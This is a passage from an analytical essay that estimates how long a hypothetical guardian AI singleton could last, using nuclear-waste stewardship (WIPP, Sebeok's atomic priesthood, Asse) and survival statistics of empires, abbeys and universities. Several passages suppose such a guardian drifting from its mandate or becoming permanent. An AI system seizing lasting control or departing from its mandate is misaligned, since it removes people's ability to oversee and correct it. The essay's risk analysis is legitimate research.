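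The physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, raised the problem in *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy* (1972). He wrote that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society, offering almost unlimited energy in return for unusually vigilant and long-lived institutions. Weinberg thought waste would cause little trouble as long as there were always intelligent people to deal with surprises. Burying it in a salt mine would leave them less to do, but someone might still have to stop people from drilling into it. He compared the people needed for this to the "military priesthood", then less than 30 years old, that guarded against accidental use of nuclear weapons.

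### Sebeok's relay and the atomic priesthood

In the early 1980s the US Department of Energy set up a Human Interference Task Force to study how to keep future people from accidentally breaking into buried waste. Its report, *Reducing the likelihood of future human activities that could affect geologic high-level waste repositories* (1984), concluded that permanent markers and widely distributed records could greatly reduce the risk for "perhaps thousands of years".

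One of its consultants was Thomas Sebeok, an expert in semiotics, the study of signs. Sebeok (1982) published a version of his own report in *Pandora's Box*, and the government printed the report in 1984. He argued that any message decays because its meaning depends on conventions that change. English speakers today can't read Old English without studying it. Gestures also depend on convention. A ring made with thumb and forefinger means "OK" in the United States, money in Japan and "worthless" in the south of France. Even a simple drawing of a crowd could be read as people dancing or fighting.

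Sebeok recommended repeating the warning in as many forms as possible, so that readers who misunderstood one could use another. A marker might combine words and pictures with a tiny sealed sample of the waste. But he didn't think any message could be relied on for 10,000 years, so he proposed a relay. The first message would be written for the next three generations, and a second would ask people to rewrite the warning about 250 years later and pass on the same request.

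The relay would need about 40 renewals in 10,000 years. If missing one ended the relay, each renewal could have at most a 1 in 380 risk of failure for the relay to have a 90% chance of lasting the full period. But one missed renewal would probably not make the warning unreadable, because people can still easily read English from 250 years ago and, with some help, Chaucer's English from more than 600 years ago.

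Sebeok saw that later generations might ignore the request. To enforce it, he suggested an "atomic priesthood", his name for a committee of physicists, radiation doctors, linguists and other experts. It would choose its own members and be independent of the government. Only the committee would know the truth about the site. Sebeok's "false trail" for everyone else was a legend, retold in a yearly ritual, that would make them avoid the place out of superstition.

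The folklore specialists he consulted knew of no precedent except the curses on some Egyptian tombs, which hadn't stopped robbers. The plan also depended on deceiving the public. If people discovered that the curse was false, they might stop believing the real warning too. And a committee that chose its own members and controlled the facts could use people's fear to gain power, while outsiders couldn't tell which of its orders were necessary for safety.

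The priests might also forget why the ritual existed. Sebeok credits the novelist Arsen Darnay with an earlier version of the idea, and in Darnay's novel *Karma* (1978), the priests at a waste site come to seek out radiation. This is fiction, but real institutions have also lost their founding purpose. The Catholic Church has lasted for many centuries, but that doesn't show that a religion would preserve a technical instruction whose reason most believers had never heard.

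The task force left the priesthood out of its final report.

### Designing a warning for New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a repository for nuclear weapons waste, about 650 metres down in a layer of salt near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Salt flows slowly under pressure, so it should gradually close around the waste and seal it in. Trauth, Hora and Guzowski (1993), in *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion*, report that human intrusion seemed to be the only credible way for radioactive material to get out. Companies drill for oil and gas in the area.

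No experiment can show what people will be doing in New Mexico in 8,000 years, so Sandia National Laboratories asked experts for their judgment. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes four teams that imagined future societies near the site. One considered a deep tunnel between cities that happened to cut through the repository. Another thought oil and gas drilling would stop within 500 years, because the fuel would be gone or people would no longer use it. Two of the four advised leaving the site unmarked to avoid attracting curious people.

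Sandia then asked 13 other experts, in two teams, to design markers. Team A wanted the place itself to feel threatening. Huge jagged banks of earth would surround an open square. Stone walls in the square would carry warnings in seven languages, with space for an eighth. Four rooms buried inside the corner banks would hold more detailed information, and erosion would eventually expose them if nobody dug them up first. Each room's entrance would be big enough for a person but too small to take the inscribed slabs out through. The team assumed that someone, somewhere, would still be able to translate ancient writing, because literacy has never disappeared since it first developed.

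Team B's plan relied more on people believing the warnings. The team insisted that the messages be truthful, which ruled out anything like Sebeok's false trail. It also wanted to mark only the ground directly above the waste. If the markers covered a larger area, people might drill near the edge, find nothing and conclude that the warning was false. Team B rejected the advice to leave the site unmarked because companies were already drilling nearby.

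Both teams estimated the chances that their markers would survive and that visitors would understand them. They considered several kinds of intruder, including people drilling for water, mining companies and archaeologists. Trauth and colleagues report that the markers' estimated effectiveness fell over time and depended on who was intruding, why, and how advanced their technology was.

Neither team estimated how likely people who understood the warning would be to obey it. Team A said that its job was done once people understood, because any digging after that would be deliberate. The government's rules also allowed planners to assume that an informed intruder would stop. A forecast of whether people would stay away has to include the chance that they would understand the warning and dig anyway. If the markers had a 90% chance of surviving, a 90% chance of then being understood and a 90%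 chance of then being obeyed, the warning would have a 73% chance of working.

Real warnings have a mixed record. In 1953 the Hooker Chemical company sold its waste dump at Love Canal, in New York State, to the local school board. The company mentioned the buried chemicals in the deed, but the board built a school there within two years, and the government began moving families away in 1978. In the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, a stone put up less than 80 years before the 2011 tsunami carried a warning not to build below it. Residents knew why the stone was there and obeyed the warning, and the tsunami stopped short of their houses.

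### The hundred-year rule

Waste regulators distinguish between active and passive institutional control. Active control needs people on duty, such as guards, inspectors and repair crews. Passive control includes markers, archives and legal restrictions on land use, which are supposed to work without constant attention.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the main rule for repositories like WIPP in 1985. Operators should maintain active control for as long as practicable, but they may not count on it in their safety calculations for more than 100 years after disposal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar limit for shallow burial sites that take less dangerous waste. Engineers at WIPP therefore had to plan for the remaining 9,900 years without guards. *The use of protective barriers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* reviews physical obstacles to drilling that would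 have to work for that whole period.

The EPA required markers at WIPP but was reluctant to rely on them. In 1996 the Department of Energy claimed that markers and records would prevent 99% of accidental drilling for several centuries after the guards left. The EPA approved the repository in 1998 but refused to give the department credit for this, partly because no panel of experts had produced the figure.

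| Protection at WIPP | How long the safety case could count on it |
|---|---|
| Guards, fences and maintenance | 100 years |
| Markers and records | Required, but given no credit in 1998 |
| Salt and rock | 10,000 years |

So the Department of Energy had to show that WIPP would meet the release limits even if companies drilled there after the first century as often as they had in the surrounding region. That was much harder than showing that a good guard would keep them away.

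The 100-year limit is a cautious policy, not an estimate of how long guards would last. Even an ancient empire had about a 63% chance of lasting that long, so the rule leaves out some later protection that people would probably receive. But it also counts protection during the first century as certain, which is generous given the same 63% figure.

WIPP's record is a reason for some caution even about the first century. The repository opened in 1999, and in February 2014 a drum burst underground and released radioactive material. Workers at Los Alamos had mistakenly packed the drum with an organic absorbent, a kind of cat litter, that reacted with the waste. This happened even though the guards were on duty and the salt was sound. The repository took no more waste for almost three years.

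In *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000), a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, took a similar view of land contaminated by the nuclear weapons programme. It told planners to assume that many barriers and arrangements for looking after the sites would eventually fail, and that some of what scientists then believed about the waste would prove wrong. It preferred removing contamination, where possible, to leaving it in place and relying on someone to watch it.

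### Keeping the memory alive

Regulators refuse to rely on memory, but people have still tried to preserve it. Between 2011 and 2018 the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, ran a project on keeping records, knowledge and memory of repositories. Its 2019 final report recommends using many methods together because any one of them could fail. It lists 35, including archives, markers, museums and local traditions. One is a short file for ordinary readers explaining what a repository contains and why nobody should disturb it, with copies in many places. Specialists would have a larger collection of essential records.

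This approach keeps some of Sebeok's redundancy without his secrecy. If thousands of people know the reason for a warning, no small group can change it or lose it for everyone. An open archive could protect a guardian AI's mandate in a similar way. The archive wouldn't prevent the guardian from drifting from its mandate, but people could compare what it was doing with what its founders had intended.

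Finland and Sweden have gone furthest towards burying spent fuel from power stations. Both plan to put it in copper canisters surrounded by clay, more than 400 metres down in hard rock. The Finnish company Posiva applied for an operating licence in 2021 and began a trial run without spent fuel in 2024. The Swedish company SKB started building at Forsmark in January 2025 and hopes to begin disposal in the 2030s. Neither country had buried any spent fuel by the end of 2025.

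Posiva wrote in a 2012 safety report that the probability of accidental human intrusion is "impossible to define". Its repository is designed to need no guardian once sealed, but Posiva expects to seal it only around 2120, so it will need about a century of competent management first.

### Rolling stewardship

Some environmental groups think leaving the waste alone is a mistake. They prefer rolling stewardship, in which people keep the waste where they can watch and move it, and each generation trains the next to do the same. Joanna Macy, a Buddhist scholar and activist, promoted a version called nuclear guardianship in the 1990s. Gordon Edwards of the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility has proposed a formal handover every 20 years, when the old guardians would teach the new ones and check the containers.

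Supporters of guarded storage say that engineers can misjudge the rock, and that the mistake is hard to correct once the waste is buried. Their best example is Asse, an old salt mine in Germany where workers put about 126,000 drums of radioactive waste between 1967 and 1978. Water later began leaking in, and since 2013 German law has required the operator to try to get the drums out, which will take decades and cost billions of euros. If the waste had stayed in a building, its guardians could have moved it much more easily. Future generations might also find a use for it, or a better way to make it safe.

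Their opponents reply that the waste would then depend on every generation being rich and peaceful enough to look after it. War is an obvious danger. Russian forces captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022, while spent fuel was stored there in containers outdoors. Later generations would also have to pay to guard waste from generating electricity they never used.

The danger of a lapse in guardianship depends heavily on the containers. In 1982 Sebeok described a steel tank at West Valley, New York, that held 560,000 gallons of liquid waste. The waste would be dangerous for thousands of years, but the tank was expected to last only 40. Engineers acted in time, sealing most of the radioactivity in solid glass between 1996 and 2002. If everyone had walked away in 1982, the tank might have leaked within a generation, whereas the glass can safely be left alone for much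 longer.

Stewardship and disposal can also be combined. French law requires waste in a deep repository to remain retrievable for at least 100 years, so people could correct an early mistake but wouldn't have to guard the waste forever if none appeared. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a US national repository in 1987, but the government abandoned the project after years of opposition from the state. The country still guards most of its spent fuel at the power stations that produced it, though it never decided to rely on stewardship.

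### Choosing to need a guardian

A repository is meant to stay safe after its guards have gone, but a guardian AI is meant to keep the world safe by staying. Part of the reason is that the dangers differ. Waste slowly becomes less radioactive, and it sits in one known place, where a layer of salt can isolate people from it. An engineered pathogen can't be contained that way because it could come from any well-equipped laboratory, and making one may get easier as technology improves.

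Some protection against catastrophes could still be passive, or nearly so. Buildings that filter germs from the air would protect people from a new pathogen even if nobody had predicted it. Food stores would help them survive a failed harvest, whatever caused it. These defences need maintenance, but they wouldn't all stop working on the day a guardian failed. A guardian that built them in its early decades would make its own failure less dangerous, much as the engineers at West Valley made a lapse in guarding less dangerous by turning liquid waste into glass.

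Whether a 100-year limit would make sense for a guardian AI depends on why people distrust human guards beyond that. Human guards retire, and their replacements may never learn why the job matters. Guards get bored when nothing happens for decades. Their government may collapse or stop paying them. Most of these problems needn't apply to a guardian AI, so it could well outlast human guards.

Other reasons have little to do with the guards being human. Future people may want something the guards forbid, as an oil company might want to drill through WIPP, and they may have enough political influence to get it. Planners can also be wrong about the danger, as they were at Asse, where loyal guards would not have made the leaking mine any safer.

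The EPA refused credit for the markers because the Department of Energy hadn't justified the 99% figure. It didn't need to conclude that the markers would fail. A guardian AI's makers would have even less evidence to offer, since nobody has ever run one, whereas people have been putting up warning stones for centuries.

Trusting guards too much is also a worse mistake than trusting them too little. If engineers ignore guards who turn out to last 1,000 years, they spend more than necessary on rock and concrete, but if they depend on guards who disappear after 150 years, people may be exposed to the waste. The same reasoning applies to a guardian AI, with far more lives at stake. If the EPA's rule applied to the guardian, its makers would have to show that people would be acceptably safe with it switched off from year 100. They would then have to start building other defences long before they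 knew whether the guardian would fail.

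## What centuries of data can say about deep time

Any 10,000-year forecast for a guardian AI based on human history takes a yearly risk measured over a few centuries and applies it to a much longer period. This works only if the forecaster chose the right institutions and counted their lifespans correctly, and if the same risks would continue.

### Choosing a reference class

The choice of reference class can change the answer from almost impossible to almost certain.

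| Class | Basis for the forecast | Chance of lasting another 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil databases | At least 13% risk a year | effectively zero |
| Ancient empires | 0.45% risk a year | about 2 in 10^20 |
| Benedictine abbeys | 0.18% risk a year | about 1 in 60 million |
| Universities active in 1520 | 0.05% risk a year | 0.7% |
| The Catholic Church | Median rule, at an age of 2,000 years | 17% |
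| Mammal species | Average life of about a million years | 99% |

A guardian AI would be software, but it would also hold power like an empire and follow a founding text like an abbey. With copies all over the world, it might be as hard to wipe out as a widespread species. The lifespans of software, empires, abbeys and species don't show which of these similarities matters most.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects the other main accounts of probability as well as the one that defines probability as a frequency within a class. A forecaster who treats a probability as a credence, or degree of belief, still needs a reason to hold that degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that the hard part is working out which objective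 facts should constrain a credence.

A common remedy is to use the narrowest class that still has enough members for reliable statistics. A doctor, for example, can look at patients of the same age with the same illness. For a guardian AI, the class is empty almost as soon as it is narrowed. Some institutions, such as the Dutch water boards, have a protective mandate, but none has been a singleton or superintelligent.

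*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its predictions are right on average and change its classes if they aren't. People living under a guardian AI would have only one case, and they might not discover that they had chosen the wrong class until the guardian failed.

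### Missing, unfinished and disputed lifespans

Short-lived institutions leave few records, which can inflate estimates of how long institutions last, but the error can be small. Suppose historians have missed every state that lasted less than 20 years. If all states face the same constant risk, the omission adds exactly 20 years to the average lifespan, so a measured average of 220 years means a true average of 200. The error is much larger if new states are especially fragile. If half of them fell within 20 years without leaving a trace, a new state's chance of lasting 50 years would be about 43%, not the 80% implied by the measured average.

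Human history also can't include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a safety argument that overlooked this. Physicists had argued that an American particle collider, the RHIC, was safe partly because similar natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and still found the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

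If a guardian's failure would kill everyone, the people under it would always see a record with no such failure, whether the guardian was safe or they had been lucky. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence.

Institutions that still exist have unfinished lifespans, which statisticians call censored. Treating these institutions as if they had just ended makes the yearly risk of ending look too high. Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of endings by the total years that all the institutions have existed, including those that still exist. For the 150 Benedictine foundations, this lowers the estimated risk from 0.22% to 0.18% a year.

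The correction assumes that living institutions face the same risk as those that have ended did. It also can't provide data on ages that no institution has reached, and no human organisation is known to be even 5,000 years old. Ord warns that a new phenomenon that nobody has modelled could cut off the longest lifespans.

It can also be unclear whether an old institution has had one life or several. Rijnland, the Dutch water board, has existed continuously for at least 771 years, but in that time it replaced its landholders' labour with a tax, lost its courts and merged with its neighbours. If each of these changes counts as the start of a new institution, Rijnland has had four lives averaging 193 years, close to the average for ancient empires. Whether it seems unusually long-lived therefore depends on how the changes are counted.

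### Each state had only one run

Even a complete list of lifespans couldn't show how a single institution ages, because the weakest institutions tend to end first, and their loss can lower the group's average risk while every remaining member is getting weaker.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows how far this ambiguity goes. Ord had concluded from the shape of a curve in METR's test results that an AI agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the risk within each task could fall, stay constant or rise and still produce a curve of that shape, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. More data of the same kind therefore wouldn't show which is true.

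Repeating the tasks might show whether the risk of failure is constant or rises during a task. If the risk is constant, finishing a one-hour task twice is as hard as finishing one two-hour task. If it rises, the two-hour task is harder. Using an older release of METR's data, Zhao found evidence of rising risk in all five frontier models, contrary to Ord's conclusion. This finding depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in a newer release the result varies with how METR obtained its human task times.

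Engineers could run a guardian AI many times in simulation to find out whether it was sturdy or lucky, which historians can't do with the Roman Empire. They would have to be careful, because runs launched together may fail for a shared reason, such as faulty equipment. Zhao warns that such shared failures can make a risk appear to rise within tasks when it doesn't.

### The 300,000-year test

A guardian needs a yearly risk of about 0.001% to have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years. It would take an extremely long time to show from experience alone that its risk is that low.

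Suppose a group of institutions has existed for N years in total without a failure. If each has a yearly risk λ, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λN). To rule out a risk of λ or more with 95% confidence, that chance has to be no higher than 5%, so

N ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

If λ is 0.001%, N is about 300,000 institution-years. The Benedictine foundations had a combined total of about 69,000, which would be far too few even if none had closed, and about 125 of them closed. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 470,000 institution-years.

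A thousand institutions could run for a combined 300,000 years in three centuries. But none would be older than 300, so the test would provide no evidence about the risk at age 5,000. The years also count in full only if the institutions fail independently. A thousand copies of one guardian might all have the same hidden flaw, and would then be little better evidence than a single copy. A singleton on Earth couldn't have independent counterparts running beside it, so it would need to run for 300,000 years by itself, roughly as long as our species has existed.

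### Calendar years may be the wrong clock

All of these risks are measured per calendar year, which may be the wrong unit for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* instead measures risk by the time a human would need for the task. A guardian's risk might depend on how many decisions it makes or how much the world changes around it.

Human history doesn't help much in choosing between these units. People have always thought at about the same speed, so a state that lasted twice as long usually made about twice as many decisions.

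In their report for Forethought, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up wars and shifts of power, because both depend largely on social processes and technological progress, which faster thinking would accelerate. They quote Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines a society of human minds running on computers, where a typical member might experience a thousand years while ordinary humans experience one. Hanson thought it would be hard to give much assurance that such a society would stay stable for tens of thousands of its own years, or a few decades for ordinary humans.

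If a guardian thought a thousand times as fast as people, and all its risk depended on thinking time, the empires' half-life of 152 years would shrink to about eight weeks. That is an extreme case, because many dangers wouldn't speed up. Asteroids would arrive at the same rate, and human elites would still take decades to multiply. But disputes between the guardian's agents, or mistakes in applying its mandate, might well come more often.

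Risks that depend on thinking time could dominate a guardian's total risk even if they were only a small share of the empires'. Suppose they made up 1% of the empires' risk, or 0.0045% a year. For a guardian that thinks a thousand times faster, they would come to 4.5% a year, which is ten times the empires' entire risk.

Speed would help a guardian too. It would have much longer to consider each move by a human attacker, and in 300 calendar years it could gain 300,000 years of practice making decisions. That might be enough to test its judgment on routine cases, but not its response to a kind of attack that happens once every 50 calendar years.

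The risk might eventually stop if it depends on new technology. According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), advanced AI will probably compress many technological developments into years or decades. Once a society had discovered essentially everything it could, new inventions would no longer disrupt it. If 20 major upheavals remained and each had a 1% chance of ending the guardian, it would have an 82% chance of surviving them all, whether they took 20 years or 10,000.

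### A forecast that depends on one number

A forecaster who can't choose between history and engineering could combine them. Suppose the forecaster has a credence of 20% that a guardian's hazard is practically zero, and 80% that it is the empires' 0.45% a year. The chance of surviving to year t is then

S(t) = 0.2 + 0.8e^(−t/220)

At 10,000 years the second term has almost vanished, so the chance of survival is 20%, nearly all of it from the near-zero case.

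The forecaster should also update on how long the guardian has already lasted. An institution with the same hazard as the empires has about a 1.1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the guardian did last that long, the credence in near-zero hazard would rise from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.011), or about 96%. The table shows the results for other starting credences.

| Credence in near-zero hazard at the start | After 100 years of survival | After 1,000 years of survival | Chance that a new guardian lasts 10,000 years |
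|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 49% | 1% |
| 20% | 28% | 96% | 20% |
| 50% | 61% | 99% | 50% |

The last column is a copy of the first, so the forecaster gets back the same guess about near-zero hazard that they put in. The empires' record barely changes the 10,000-year forecast, although it does affect how quickly the forecaster learns.

The forecaster can't get the first number from history, because no institution in the record had the technology that is supposed to make near-zero hazard possible. The forecaster also can't use the probability of at least 20% that Finnveden and colleagues give, because that is the chance that a trillion-year society is feasible at all.

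One could estimate the number by multiplying its parts. If there were an 80% chance that a near-zero hazard was feasible, a 50% chance that the makers would try to achieve it, and a 50% chance that they would succeed, the result would be 20%. Each figure is still a judgment about engineering or politics, but people can at least argue about them separately.

The 96% also depends on considering only the two extreme hazards. Suppose the forecaster moves 20 points of credence from the empires' hazard to a middling hazard of 0.05% a year, like that of the old universities. A guardian with that hazard would have a 61% chance of lasting 1,000 years, so surviving that long wouldn't rule it out. After 1,000 years of survival, the credence in near-zero hazard would rise only to 61%. The chance of reaching 10,000 years also depends on what "near zero" means. If it meant 0.01% a year, a new guardian's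 chance would be about 7%, not 20%.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A guardian's makers might try to calculate its risk from its design instead. Ord and colleagues explain why a very low result would deserve suspicion. Let X be a catastrophe and A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if so. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

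*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a more extreme figure, from a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle collider near Geneva, at less than 1 in 10^40. No human argument is reliable enough for anyone to take such a number at face value, though the disaster may well be that unlikely.

Serious flaws in scientific work aren't rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a biomedical database would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An argument can fail through its theory, through the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or through its calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the explosion was 15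 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

A calculation about a guardian could go wrong in the same way. In the earlier error-correction example, 11 independent copies of a bit reduced the chance of a wrong majority to about 1 in 2 billion. If there is also a one in a million chance that a single fault damages most of the copies, the real risk is about 2,000 times higher, even though the arithmetic is correct.

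Over long periods, the calculated risk may matter much less than the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose the makers calculate a risk of one in a billion a year and are 99% sure of their argument. Suppose also that if the argument is wrong, the guardian faces the same yearly risk as the empires. Over 10,000 years, the calculated risk adds up to 1 in 100,000, while the possibility of a flawed argument adds almost 1%. Being 99% sure would also be difficult. One safety argument for the RHIC needed about 30 steps. If a guardian's argument had 30 steps, each independently 99% likely to be right, the whole argument would have a 74% chance of being sound.

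A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. Physicists assessing the safety of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it produced would quickly evaporate. In case that was wrong, they also used the survival of very dense stars to rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. A guardian's makers might argue that it would keep its goal, and that other AI systems would stop it if it didn't. But if the other systems had the same flaw, both arguments could fail.

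Ord and colleagues note that doubt also lowers probabilities extremely close to 1. A forecaster who uses the empires' record to call a guardian's failure within 10,000 years practically certain therefore has the same problem as an engineer who calls the guardian's safety practically certain. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if their method had a 90% chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise about a hundredfold.

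### Should the human record count?

The best reason to discard the human record is that it comes from a world without advanced AI. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but always settles in one slot. Past rulers died, couldn't choose the next generation's values and couldn't build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. If AI removes those limits, we would expect the past five thousand years to have been full of upheaval whether or not lasting stability is about to become possible.

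Finnveden and colleagues add that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the society has a 63% chance of entering one within 1,000 years. Until then, its history would look as changeable as ours.

This is a strong reason not to extend the empires' 0.45% to a guardian that works as intended. But it doesn't show that such a guardian would be the stable outcome. The world could instead settle into a bad dictatorship or extinction, or a guardian could become permanent only after drifting from its mandate.

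The best case for using the record of human institutions is that people would have to build the guardian and get it through its early years. They would work in companies and governments with deadlines, rivals and changing leaders, which the record covers well. Some causes of failure, such as outdated rules and unforeseen cases, also don't depend on anyone being mortal.

Founders have also been very bad at predicting how long their creations would last. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace worship of the other gods with worship of the sun disc, and gave one monument a name meaning that the disc's monuments would be sturdy forever. After his death, Egyptians returned to the old gods and demolished many of his buildings. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. These failures suggest that a founder's confidence is very weak evidence that a regime will last. They aren't evidence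 against error-correcting codes or loyal machines, since neither regime had them.

The human record is therefore more useful for estimating the chance that the makers would get something wrong than how long a well-made guardian would last. It is a reason to keep the first number in the mixture well below 100%, but it can't show whether it should be 1% or 50%.
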